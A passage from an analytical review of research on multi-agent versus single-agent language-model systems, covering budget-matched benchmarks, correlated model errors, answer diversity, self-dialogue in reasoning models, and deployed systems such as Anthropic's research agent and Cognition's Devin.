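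The large differences in turns make it unclear what the study held equal. The paper describes the matching both as an equal maximum number of steps and as an equal number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per task. Its other figures are hard to reconcile with either description. The listed settings allow a single agent ten steps but a decentralised team 27, with three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often overall, yet the paper reports about three times as many successes per token for single agents, which is possible only if the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens.

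If the teams did have more computation, their losses are stronger evidence against using teams, and their gains are weaker evidence for it. Ten steps may be too few for one agent to cover a merger's news, filings and operations. An agent with 27 steps could have worked through all three in turn, so the finance result may be partly due to the extra steps. The result would still matter to someone who needs the analysis quickly, because three agents can search at once.

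### How far the results carry

Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from Terminal-Bench, so each task is worth five percentage points on its benchmark. GPT-5 solved 65% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 70% in a decentralised team, a difference of one task, and the margin of error on each figure is about 20 points. *PACE* (2026), which pools budget-matched comparisons, re-analysed 18 results from these two benchmarks and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents on average. Averaging over the models makes this result more reliable than any single comparison, but it still rests on the same 40 tasks.

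The regression explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates between configurations when tested on results left out of the fitting (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, which used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the measures of coordination added little to the prediction. The study measured each coordination measure once per kind of team and applied the same value to every benchmark, which made their effects hard to separate.

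One of those measures, error amplification, estimates how far mistakes spread through the record of the agents' work. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. By the paper's own count of failed tasks, however, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own in the regression (*p* = 0.658). An orchestrator that checks its agents' work may well catch mistakes, but the amplification figures do not show how many wrong answers this prevents.

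The regression was better at predicting the best organisation for a task than at predicting scores. Its prediction was correct for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it was wrong for three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, predicting that a hybrid team would do best when another kind of team did better each time.

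| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The journal version of the study appeared in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. On web research, the two Gemini models still benefited from collaboration, and their best teams gained 14 points. GPT-5.2 was at the 45% line and gained only three points, which could easily be chance on 100 tasks. AI companies have since released stronger models than any in the study. If the line holds, stronger models will cross it on more of today's tasks, but people will also give them harder tasks on which they start below it.

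### Thinking budgets on questions with several steps

Tran and Kiela gave their agents no tools for looking anything up, so the agents could not gather different evidence. Each question required linking several facts, as in finding the birthplace of the director of a film named only by its star. The questions came from the question sets FRAMES and MuSiQue, and those from MuSiQue all needed four linked facts. The experiments used Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes of Gemini 2.5.

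Single agents and teams had the same budget of thinking tokens, which covers intermediate reasoning but not the question or the final answer. This budget leaves out the repeated reading that several agents have to do, so it slightly favours teams.

Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team. A sequential team divided a question into steps and passed results from one agent to the next. A subtask team worked on separate parts of the question at the same time. In a roles team, two agents answered the question, a third collected facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls. In a debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In an ensemble, several agents answered separately and then a judge chose one answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all the models and both question sets.

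| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

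The single agent had the highest average at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. Its lead was clearest at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000, it led three of the five teams by less than one point, effectively a tie.

These budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well short of them, so equal budgets did not mean equal token use. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model did better alone while using fewer tokens. It answered 41.7% of questions correctly with 724 tokens, compared with 33.0% and 3,267 tokens for the ensemble.

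The comparison at the smallest budget was also unequal, this time in the teams' favour. Google's software treats a thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With a nominal budget of 100 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was 84 tokens when it worked alone and 320 in a sequential team. At least some of the teams' advantage at that budget came from the extra thinking.

Gemini's single agents also tended to stop thinking early, so Tran and Kiela tried instructing them to consider several interpretations before answering. This usually helped on MuSiQue. The main exception to the single agent's lead was debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longer instructions narrowed that gap. With 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue, while the single agent scored 41.9% with the ordinary instructions and 45.5% with the longer ones.

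### Different mistakes

The single agent and the team did not get the same questions right. Tran and Kiela compared the two sets of answers to 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Who was right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 265 |
| Single agent only | 124 |
| Sequential team only | 72 |
| Neither | 714 |

The single agent answered 33% of the questions correctly and the team 29%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have raised the score to 39%, but running both would have cost twice as much as running one.

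On the 72 questions that only the team got right, it had usually considered possibilities that the single agent never reached. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which helped only if it later checked them against the question. It had often drifted away from what was asked on the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, and in 23 of these it had written the correct answer in its reasoning and then given a different one. The single agent did the same on nine of the 72 questions it lost to the team.

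### When the single agent loses its thread

Tran and Kiela's proof, based on the data processing inequality, allows for a team to outperform a single agent that cannot use all the information it has. They tested this by damaging Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote its final answer, again on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens.

In some tests, the researchers replaced randomly chosen words with a blank symbol or with random words. The single agent did better than the sequential team with 30% of the words replaced, the gap narrowed at 50%, and the team did better at 70%. When the researchers deleted words instead, the two did equally well when the damage was moderate, but the single agent regained a small lead when it was heaviest. When they inserted irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

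Teams therefore did best when misleading or unreadable text had replaced most of the reasoning. This supports the idea that dividing the work can protect it from corruption, but the conditions were extreme. The experiment also damaged the agent's own working notes. In practice, people usually worry that an agent will overlook something in a long document. Inserting irrelevant sentences comes closest to that situation, and in that test the team never did as well as the single agent.

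### How many agents should build a website?

Adding agents can also raise the cost without clearly changing quality. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used between one and 32 agents to build web applications, such as a library system and an online shop. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people can make a project less productive.

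For each of eight applications, the researchers divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew, reached its lowest point at about eight agents in most cases, and then rose. They call this lowest point the empirical optimum.

Eight agents is an optimum only in the sense that it minimises the number of tokens used per agent. Suppose one agent uses 10,000 tokens, eight use 40,000 between them and 16 use 96,000. Use per agent is lowest with eight, at 5,000 tokens, but the application takes four times as many tokens to build as it did with one. In the experiments, total token use kept rising as teams grew. A team could also lower its use per agent by adding members that do almost nothing. The researchers did not compare the quality of the applications across team sizes, so eight may not be the number of agents that builds the best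 website.

A second experiment compared finished work. Wu, Liang and Hu designed a team of specialists reporting to a coordinator, and tested it against another multi-agent system, MetaGPT, and against Claude Code, which they treated as a single coding agent. Each comparison covered five applications.

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New team | 84% | 7,637 | 136 seconds |
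| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 seconds |
| New team | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 seconds |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 seconds |

The new team beat MetaGPT easily, but it used four times as many tokens. Against Claude Code, with nearly equal token use, it led by less than four points. It was ahead on three applications, level on one and very slightly behind on another. This slightly favours teams, but five applications are too few to be conclusive. The team was also slower on average, mostly because one application took twice as long, so it did not save time, which is the usual reason for dividing work.

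### More agents, more attempts or more thought

Other recent tests disagree about whether teams make good use of extra computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared debate and mixture-of-agents with two single-agent methods, self-consistency and self-refinement, using equal amounts of computation. In mixture-of-agents, agents write separate answers and others combine them into a better one. In self-refinement, one agent repeatedly improves its answer. The paper found that both multi-agent methods were more efficient than the single-agent methods when each used its best settings, and that mixture-of-agents did best.

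*PACE* describes one such exception among the budget-matched tests it pools, in which debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than self-consistency and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. These gains are much smaller than those in comparisons that give the team a larger budget.

The choice of single-agent method can matter as much as the choice of team. *PACE* re-analysed results by Jwalapuram and colleagues and found that teams scored higher in 42% of comparisons with an agent that reasoned through each question once, but in only 25% of comparisons with self-consistency. Both figures are somewhat unfair to the teams, because Jwalapuram and colleagues reported only each single-agent method's best score across their entries for different teams.

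Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse at coding than one alone. Yet some very long tasks appear to favour many agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million steps without error by giving each step to a separate agent, and notes that no single agent comes close. The Minecraft tasks also had steps that depended on one another, but so few that a single agent could easily keep track of them. Over a million steps, an agent that remembers everything has far more chances to become confused.

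*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also models when many separate attempts are better than longer thinking. Suppose one attempt fails on 30% of questions, and half of those failures are shared by all attempts. Voting can correct the other half, so enough attempts will bring the failure rate towards 15%. If a single agent still fails on 20% of questions however long it thinks, separate attempts will do better once the budget is large enough. But if 80% of the failures are shared, voting cannot bring the rate below 24%, and the single agent will do better.

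## Experiments on how different AI agents are from one another

Several attempts beat one long attempt only if they fail on different questions. People in a group have had different educations and remember different things. But an AI team often consists of copies of one model, and even models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same text.

Developers can make AI agents differ in three ways. They can rely on chance, because a language model picks each word partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. They can give the agents different instructions or roles, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician". Or they can use different models. Any of these methods can change how agents word their answers without changing which questions they get wrong.

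### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

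On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Models that make the same mistake harm a vote more than the same number of models making different mistakes. Suppose four of nine models choose the right answer. It will usually win if the other five spread their votes over three wrong options, but it will lose if all five choose the same wrong option.

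The researchers fitted a formula for how often two models agree, based on their accuracy and whether they come from the same company. On Helm, the formula implies the following rates.

| Accuracy of both models | Different companies | Same company |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 54% |
| Average | 60% | 62% |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% | 76% |

Accuracy mattered much more than the developer on the other leaderboard, but less on HuggingFace. There, sharing a company raised agreement between two models by about seven percentage points and sharing a basic design raised it by eight, while two models of above-average accuracy agreed about five points more than two average ones. On both leaderboards, the mistakes of a team built from the most accurate models would coincide more often.

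Models from different companies are also not always different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Accurate models are especially likely to give the same answer when the key is wrong, and counting those answers as errors would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. But such questions were rare and cannot explain most of the agreement. People also choose the same tempting wrong answers, and neither leaderboard shows how often.

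A more recent test shows that a majority vote helps less when models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

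At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers are too generous in taking this to mean that the collective "knows" the answer, because if 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

Letting one model judge the others' answers may not solve the problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

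### The Artificial Hivemind

Answers to a request for ideas can vary more than answers to a multiple-choice question, and producing more ideas is one of the main reasons to use a group. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had more than 70 models each answer every request 50 times. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

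Software compared the answers by representing the meaning of each as a long list of numbers. Two identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Using different models therefore added only a little variety beyond the chance variation among one model's answers.

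Different models sometimes produced identical wording. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models, which come from the same company, wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenged this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. In data from Jiang and colleagues, a river appeared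 in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%.

The answers were even more concentrated on one idea than the description of two clusters suggests, but they also included many rarer ideas. If five agents each gave one answer picked at random from the 750, all five would mention a river about a third of the time. Answers about time were among the least varied of those for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example makes models look more alike than they usually are.

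Their more serious objection is that a high similarity score does not show that two answers express the same idea, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format do not explain all of the similarity they found.

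Neither team collected answers from people for comparison, but Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study that did. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This similarity depends partly on the prompt, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

### Counting separate sources

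If agents overlap this much, the number of agents is a poor measure of how much a team knows. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an effective channel count, *K*, which is the number of non-redundant sources of information in a team's work. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. The idea resembles the formula for how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to, but it concerns information rather than the precision of an average.

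Yang and colleagues imagine that the evidence needed to answer a question comes in pieces, and that each channel independently finds any given piece with probability α. All *K* channels miss a piece with probability (1 − α)^*K*, which is never more than *e*^(−α*K*). On average, the team therefore recovers at least this share of the information about the answer:

1 − *e*^(−α*K*).

If α is 0.3, one channel recovers at least 26%, two recover 45%, four recover 70% and eight recover 91%. The gains shrink because each new channel mostly finds pieces that the team already has.

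The formula gives only a guaranteed minimum, so a uniform team may still recover more than a mixed team with a higher minimum. The formula also takes *K* as given, so only experiments can show whether different roles or different models add channels.

Yang and colleagues ran such experiments with three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven sets of questions. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted or debated over four rounds. The table gives the best average score that each kind of team reached at any size.

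| What differs between agents | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Roles | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Models | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Models and roles | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Giving agents different roles added almost nothing when they all used the same model, but it added five or six points when they used different models. In a separate comparison, every team drew on the same three models and made the same number of agent calls. Eight agents with different roles scored 79.6% by voting, and eight with the same role scored 72.6%. The teams may still have used somewhat different amounts of computation, because some agents may write more per call.

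The paper's headline result is that, under voting, two agents with different models and roles scored 67.7%, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3%. The pair's advantage must have come from better individual answers or from a tie-breaking rule that favoured the better agent, because voting itself cannot have caused it. If a coin toss settles the two agents' disagreements, their vote is right as often as they are on average, and if one agent always wins, the vote is as accurate as that agent.

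The choice of models may also have helped the pair. The score for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model, while a pair includes at most two of the models and may leave out the weakest. On school arithmetic problems, a single agent averaged 50.8% and a two-agent team scored 86.5%, a gain far too large for a vote between two agents to produce. The larger mixed teams are better evidence for diversity because four or more agents can outvote a mistake, but the table compares them with the average of the three models rather than with the best one.

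Yang and colleagues also estimated the number of channels from how much the agents' written reasoning varied. On ARC, a set of science questions, the estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.5 out of a possible 16. Giving agents different roles raised the estimate by 0.15 and accuracy under voting by 0.2 percentage points, while using different models raised the estimate by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Using different models did more than assigning roles to change which questions the agents got right, even though roles made their reasoning look more varied.

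### Copies that share what they find

Copies of one model can help one another more when each can look for its own evidence. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), several agents search the web to answer the same question. Whenever an agent fills a set amount of its memory, another model writes a short note on what that agent has established, tried or ruled out. The other agents can read the notes and ask for details of anything that looks useful.

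Hu and colleagues tested teams of one to eight copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B on 100 difficult research questions. The average copy became more accurate as the team grew, but the gains levelled off at about five copies. The team's combined answer kept improving up to eight copies under each of the several aggregation rules the researchers used. Each copy also made fewer searches in a larger team, because it could use what others had already found.

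These copies differ only by chance, as Yang's identical agents did, but here chance affects what they observe. One copy may try a search term that leads to the right website while another follows a false lead. Once they share notes, the second copy has evidence it would otherwise have missed. But on a closed question, such as those in ARC, every copy starts with all the evidence it will get.

With two agents, AgentFugue did better than two other ways of organising a team. The last column shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, whose expert-level questions depend more on reasoning than on searching.

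| System, using Qwen3.5-35B | Web research | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Two agents that search separately, then combine | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| Two agents under a main agent | 45.2% | 31.5% |
| AgentFugue, two agents | 50.0% | 41.0% |

Each agent had the same budget in every team, so the results support sharing notes over the other two arrangements. They do not show that two agents beat one given the same total budget. A pair had twice the single agent's budget, and AgentFugue also had a note-writing model that the researchers had trained for the job. A fair comparison would give one agent a comparable note-taker and the whole team's budget, and let it start afresh several times and read its own notes.

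Hu and colleagues then built a mixed team by adding DeepSeek-v4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 to the Qwen agent, one at a time. Every model did better in the full team than alone. The weaker ones gained more than ten percentage points, and Kimi, the strongest, gained a few. The agents consulted one another's notes several times as often as copies of one model did, which suggests that they found more new information in them. However, all three newcomers were already better at web research than Qwen, so adding them increased the team's ability as well as its diversity. Testing a team of four Kimi agents would help to separate these two effects.

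### Crowds of scientists and crowds of AI systems

Human groups are a benchmark for how diverse an AI group could be. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026), 25 language models competed with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its estimated share of female authors, are associated with whether it discusses racial or gender inequality. They also predicted which pairs of features matter in combination, and wrote theories to explain their choices.

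Li and colleagues scored each prediction against patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in a large collection of papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random guessing would score 0.

| Task | Average scientist | All 73 scientists combined | Average AI system | All 25 AI systems combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.731 | 0.624 | 0.693 |
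| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.013 | −0.017 |

Combining predictions helped the scientists more than the AI systems on the first three tasks. On single features, individual scientists did as well as individual AI systems or slightly worse, but the scientists' combined predictions were better, although the difference was statistically significant only for race. The scientists also kept their lead when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size, from two to 25 members. Averaged over two measures and all four tasks, the scientists' predictions were 86% more diverse than the AI systems'.

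That diversity goes with a larger gain is partly a matter of arithmetic, as in Page's identity. The score depends only on the direction of a prediction, so each one can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. Arrows that point different ways partly cancel, which makes their average shorter, and the combined score is the average score divided by that length:

combined score = average score / √(1 − *d*).

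Here *d* is the average disagreement over all pairs of predictions, including each prediction paired with itself, for which disagreement is zero. For single features and race, the study's figures give a *d* of 0.504 for the scientists and 0.233 for the AI systems. The formula then gives 0.411 / √0.496 = 0.584 and 0.416 / √0.767 = 0.475, matching the table.

If two crowds have the same average individual score, the more diverse one must therefore have the higher combined score. The main finding is that the scientists disagreed with one another much more than the AI systems did, while being about as accurate individually. The formula also explains the last row, where the scientists' predictions were very diverse but combining them did not improve the score, because an average score of about zero is still about zero after it is divided. On pairs of features for race, all 73 scientists combined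 scored lower than the average AI system did alone, so diversity did not make up for a large difference in ability.

The AI systems' theories were also more alike than the scientists'. A clustering method put 92% to 100% of the AI systems' explanations in one dense group, compared with 10% to 32% of the scientists'. Independent raters still preferred the AI systems' theories when they did not know who had written them.

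Scientists and AI systems also shared some blind spots. The proportion of female authors was among the best predictors of whether a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. In the gender task, everyone who chose one pair of features got the direction of its effect wrong. Adding more participants of either kind would probably not have corrected that mistake.

Li and colleagues call their project a single case study. It covered one topic in social science, and the AI systems and scientists had unequal resources. The scientists typically spent only about two hours on the survey, which may explain some of the AI systems' individual advantage.

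### Several voices in one model

A single model may also produce some variety. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and these notes can read like a conversation. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared such notes from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with those of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about hatred, it proposed the word "deep-seated", objected that the original contained no such idea, and then weighed "hurled" against "cast".

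Another AI model counted these exchanges. After adjusting for the length of the notes, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch point of view. It did both more often on harder problems, but this alone does not show that the exchanges help, because a hard problem may cause both more arguing and more errors.

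To test for causation, Kim, Lai and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The pattern tends to occur with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The researchers strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they shifted the activity in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

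Strengthening a random pattern linked to conversation improved accuracy by about four percentage points more than strengthening a random pattern without that link, so the main result isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. But four points is far less than the 28-point improvement from the pattern the researchers selected, so most of that improvement was specific to that pattern rather than due to conversation in general.

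The intervention shows that this pattern affects accuracy, but not that a clash of perspectives is the reason. The intervention also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, and someone who says "Oh!" and then redoes a sum may catch an error without taking another point of view. In the study's statistical model, checking and similar habits account for about a fifth of the improvement. The rest is labelled a direct effect, which means only that those habits, as measured, do not explain it.

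Kim, Lai and colleagues tested the form of the notes separately, in a training experiment. They first taught small models to imitate either dialogues between several characters or one continuous line of reasoning, using the same problems with correct answers. They then rewarded the models for solving number puzzles. After 40 steps of this training, a Qwen model taught on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for one taught on monologues. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model taught on neither learned more slowly but eventually caught up with the one taught on dialogues, and it began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it.

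Dialogue can therefore help a small model learn to search for solutions. Neither experiment varied how different the voices were while keeping the amount of checking the same, so it is unknown how much diversity itself contributed. The experiments also did not compare a model's internal voices with a team of separate agents.

By the definition used here, a model that argues with itself is still a single intelligence, because all its voices use one memory. They also share the same training. This matters little in a number puzzle, since any voice can redo the sum and notice that it misses the target. A missing or false belief is harder to catch. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its sceptical voice probably believes it too, much as Dietrich and List's jurors all heard the same evidence. A different model might share the mistake, as the leaderboards show, but an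 agent that looks up the answer can discover it.

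## Multi-agent AI systems in use

Looking things up was also one of the first jobs AI companies found teams of agents useful for. Most published figures about such teams come from the companies that build them, and few compare a team with a single agent that had the same resources.

### A lead agent and its searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the company's chatbot, Claude. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the work and creates several subagents, each with its own memory. The subagents search at the same time and report what they find. The lead agent then creates more subagents or writes the answer. Another agent matches the answer's claims to their sources.

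On Anthropic's own test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The team divided up the search and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The task is decomposable because agents can look up each board independently.

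The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The team of agents probably also used far more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total.

Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance by itself. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These figures suggest that a single agent might close much of the gap with a multi-agent team if it could use as many tokens. But the team's gain was measured on a different test, so we can't conclude that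 extra tokens produced 80% of it.

It is less clear whether a single agent could do all the searches. The lead agent saves its plan separately because the system cuts off any text beyond 200,000 tokens. A single agent doing all the searches would reach that limit much sooner and would then have to start again from its own notes.

A team may still save time at equal cost. Anthropic reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Part of that saving came from each subagent running three or more tools at once, which a single agent could also do.

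Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system coordinated badly. Some created 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents distracted one another with too many updates. When the lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage without giving further detail, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now tells the lead agent to give each subagent a clear goal and limits, and to use one subagent for simple facts and more than ten only for complex research. The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish, so the slowest one can hold up the rest.

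### The argument over coding

The day before Anthropic's article appeared, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines a team of agents that has to copy Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The agent building the background misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the agent building the bird makes one that moves in the wrong way. A third agent then has to combine two pieces that do not belong together.

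Showing both agents the original request would prevent some of these mistakes, but they might still choose different visual styles. Yan argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents that cannot see one another's work will make conflicting ones. Human programmers can talk such conflicts through, but he thought that agents in 2025 could not do so reliably. He recommended a single agent that works through the job in order, with another model to summarise its history if that history gets too long.

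The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic also warned that most coding has fewer tasks that can run in parallel than research does. Agents that only search may duplicate one another's work, but they do not produce parts of a product that somebody has to fit together.

Ten months later, Cognition revised its advice. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams of agents can work well on code if only one agent writes it and the others contribute advice. By Cognition's own figures, a reviewing agent finds two bugs on average in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe.

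The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, although Yan earlier advised sharing as much as possible. Yan gives two reasons for keeping them separate. A reviewer that has not seen the instructions has to work out what the code does, and may notice that the user asked for something unsafe. It also has much less to read than an agent that has been working for hours, and models make poorer decisions as their context grows. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which of the reviewer's objections matter.

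This is consistent with Tran and Kiela's proof that extra evidence does no harm, because the proof applies only to agents that can use the evidence well. The two agents may run on the same model, so the benefit can come from separate memories without any difference in training. A single agent might get the same benefit by clearing its memory before checking its work. Cognition's figures include the bugs the reviewer found, but not the ones it missed or the number a different model would have found.

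Yan also describes letting a weaker, cheaper model ask a stronger one for help, but the weaker model was often poor at choosing when to ask and what to ask about. Pairing Claude with OpenAI's GPT models worked better, because Cognition could give each task, such as debugging or writing tests, to whichever model was better at it. Yan reports "real gains in the trickiest scenarios" but gives no figures.

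Devin can now also manage copies of itself on larger projects. The managing agent splits the work, and the copies report back to it. Yan says that getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected, partly because managing agents wrongly treated the copies as if they had the same information. He considers unstructured groups of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction".

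### How teams of agents fail

Many of these problems also appear in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of work by seven multi-agent systems. They studied 150 records closely and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result.

Six of the 14 types of failure concern coordination between agents, such as ignoring what another agent said or failing to ask for clarification. The other eight include disobeying the task and repeating a step, which a single agent can also do. Experts who labelled the records agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if two people would agree half the time by luck, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time.

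The catalogue helps developers find out why a team failed. Six of the 14 types of failure involve coordination, but some types are more common than others, so coordination may have caused more or fewer than six in every 14 failures. The records of teams also cannot show whether a single agent would have succeeded on the same tasks.

The types of failure also depend on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems in the catalogue shared a workspace and an orchestrator. When agents work for different people and keep their information private, new failures appear. One agent may have a capability that the others never discover, like Hayek's warehouse manager who knows about spare roof tiles that nobody asks for.

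### Translating Bun

Yan mentions impressive projects in which many agents wrote code at once, including a web browser and a compiler. He notes that they all had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. A later project shows how much such a test can help.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust catches many of the mistakes that cause these problems before a program runs. This is a developer's account of his own work. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns it, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

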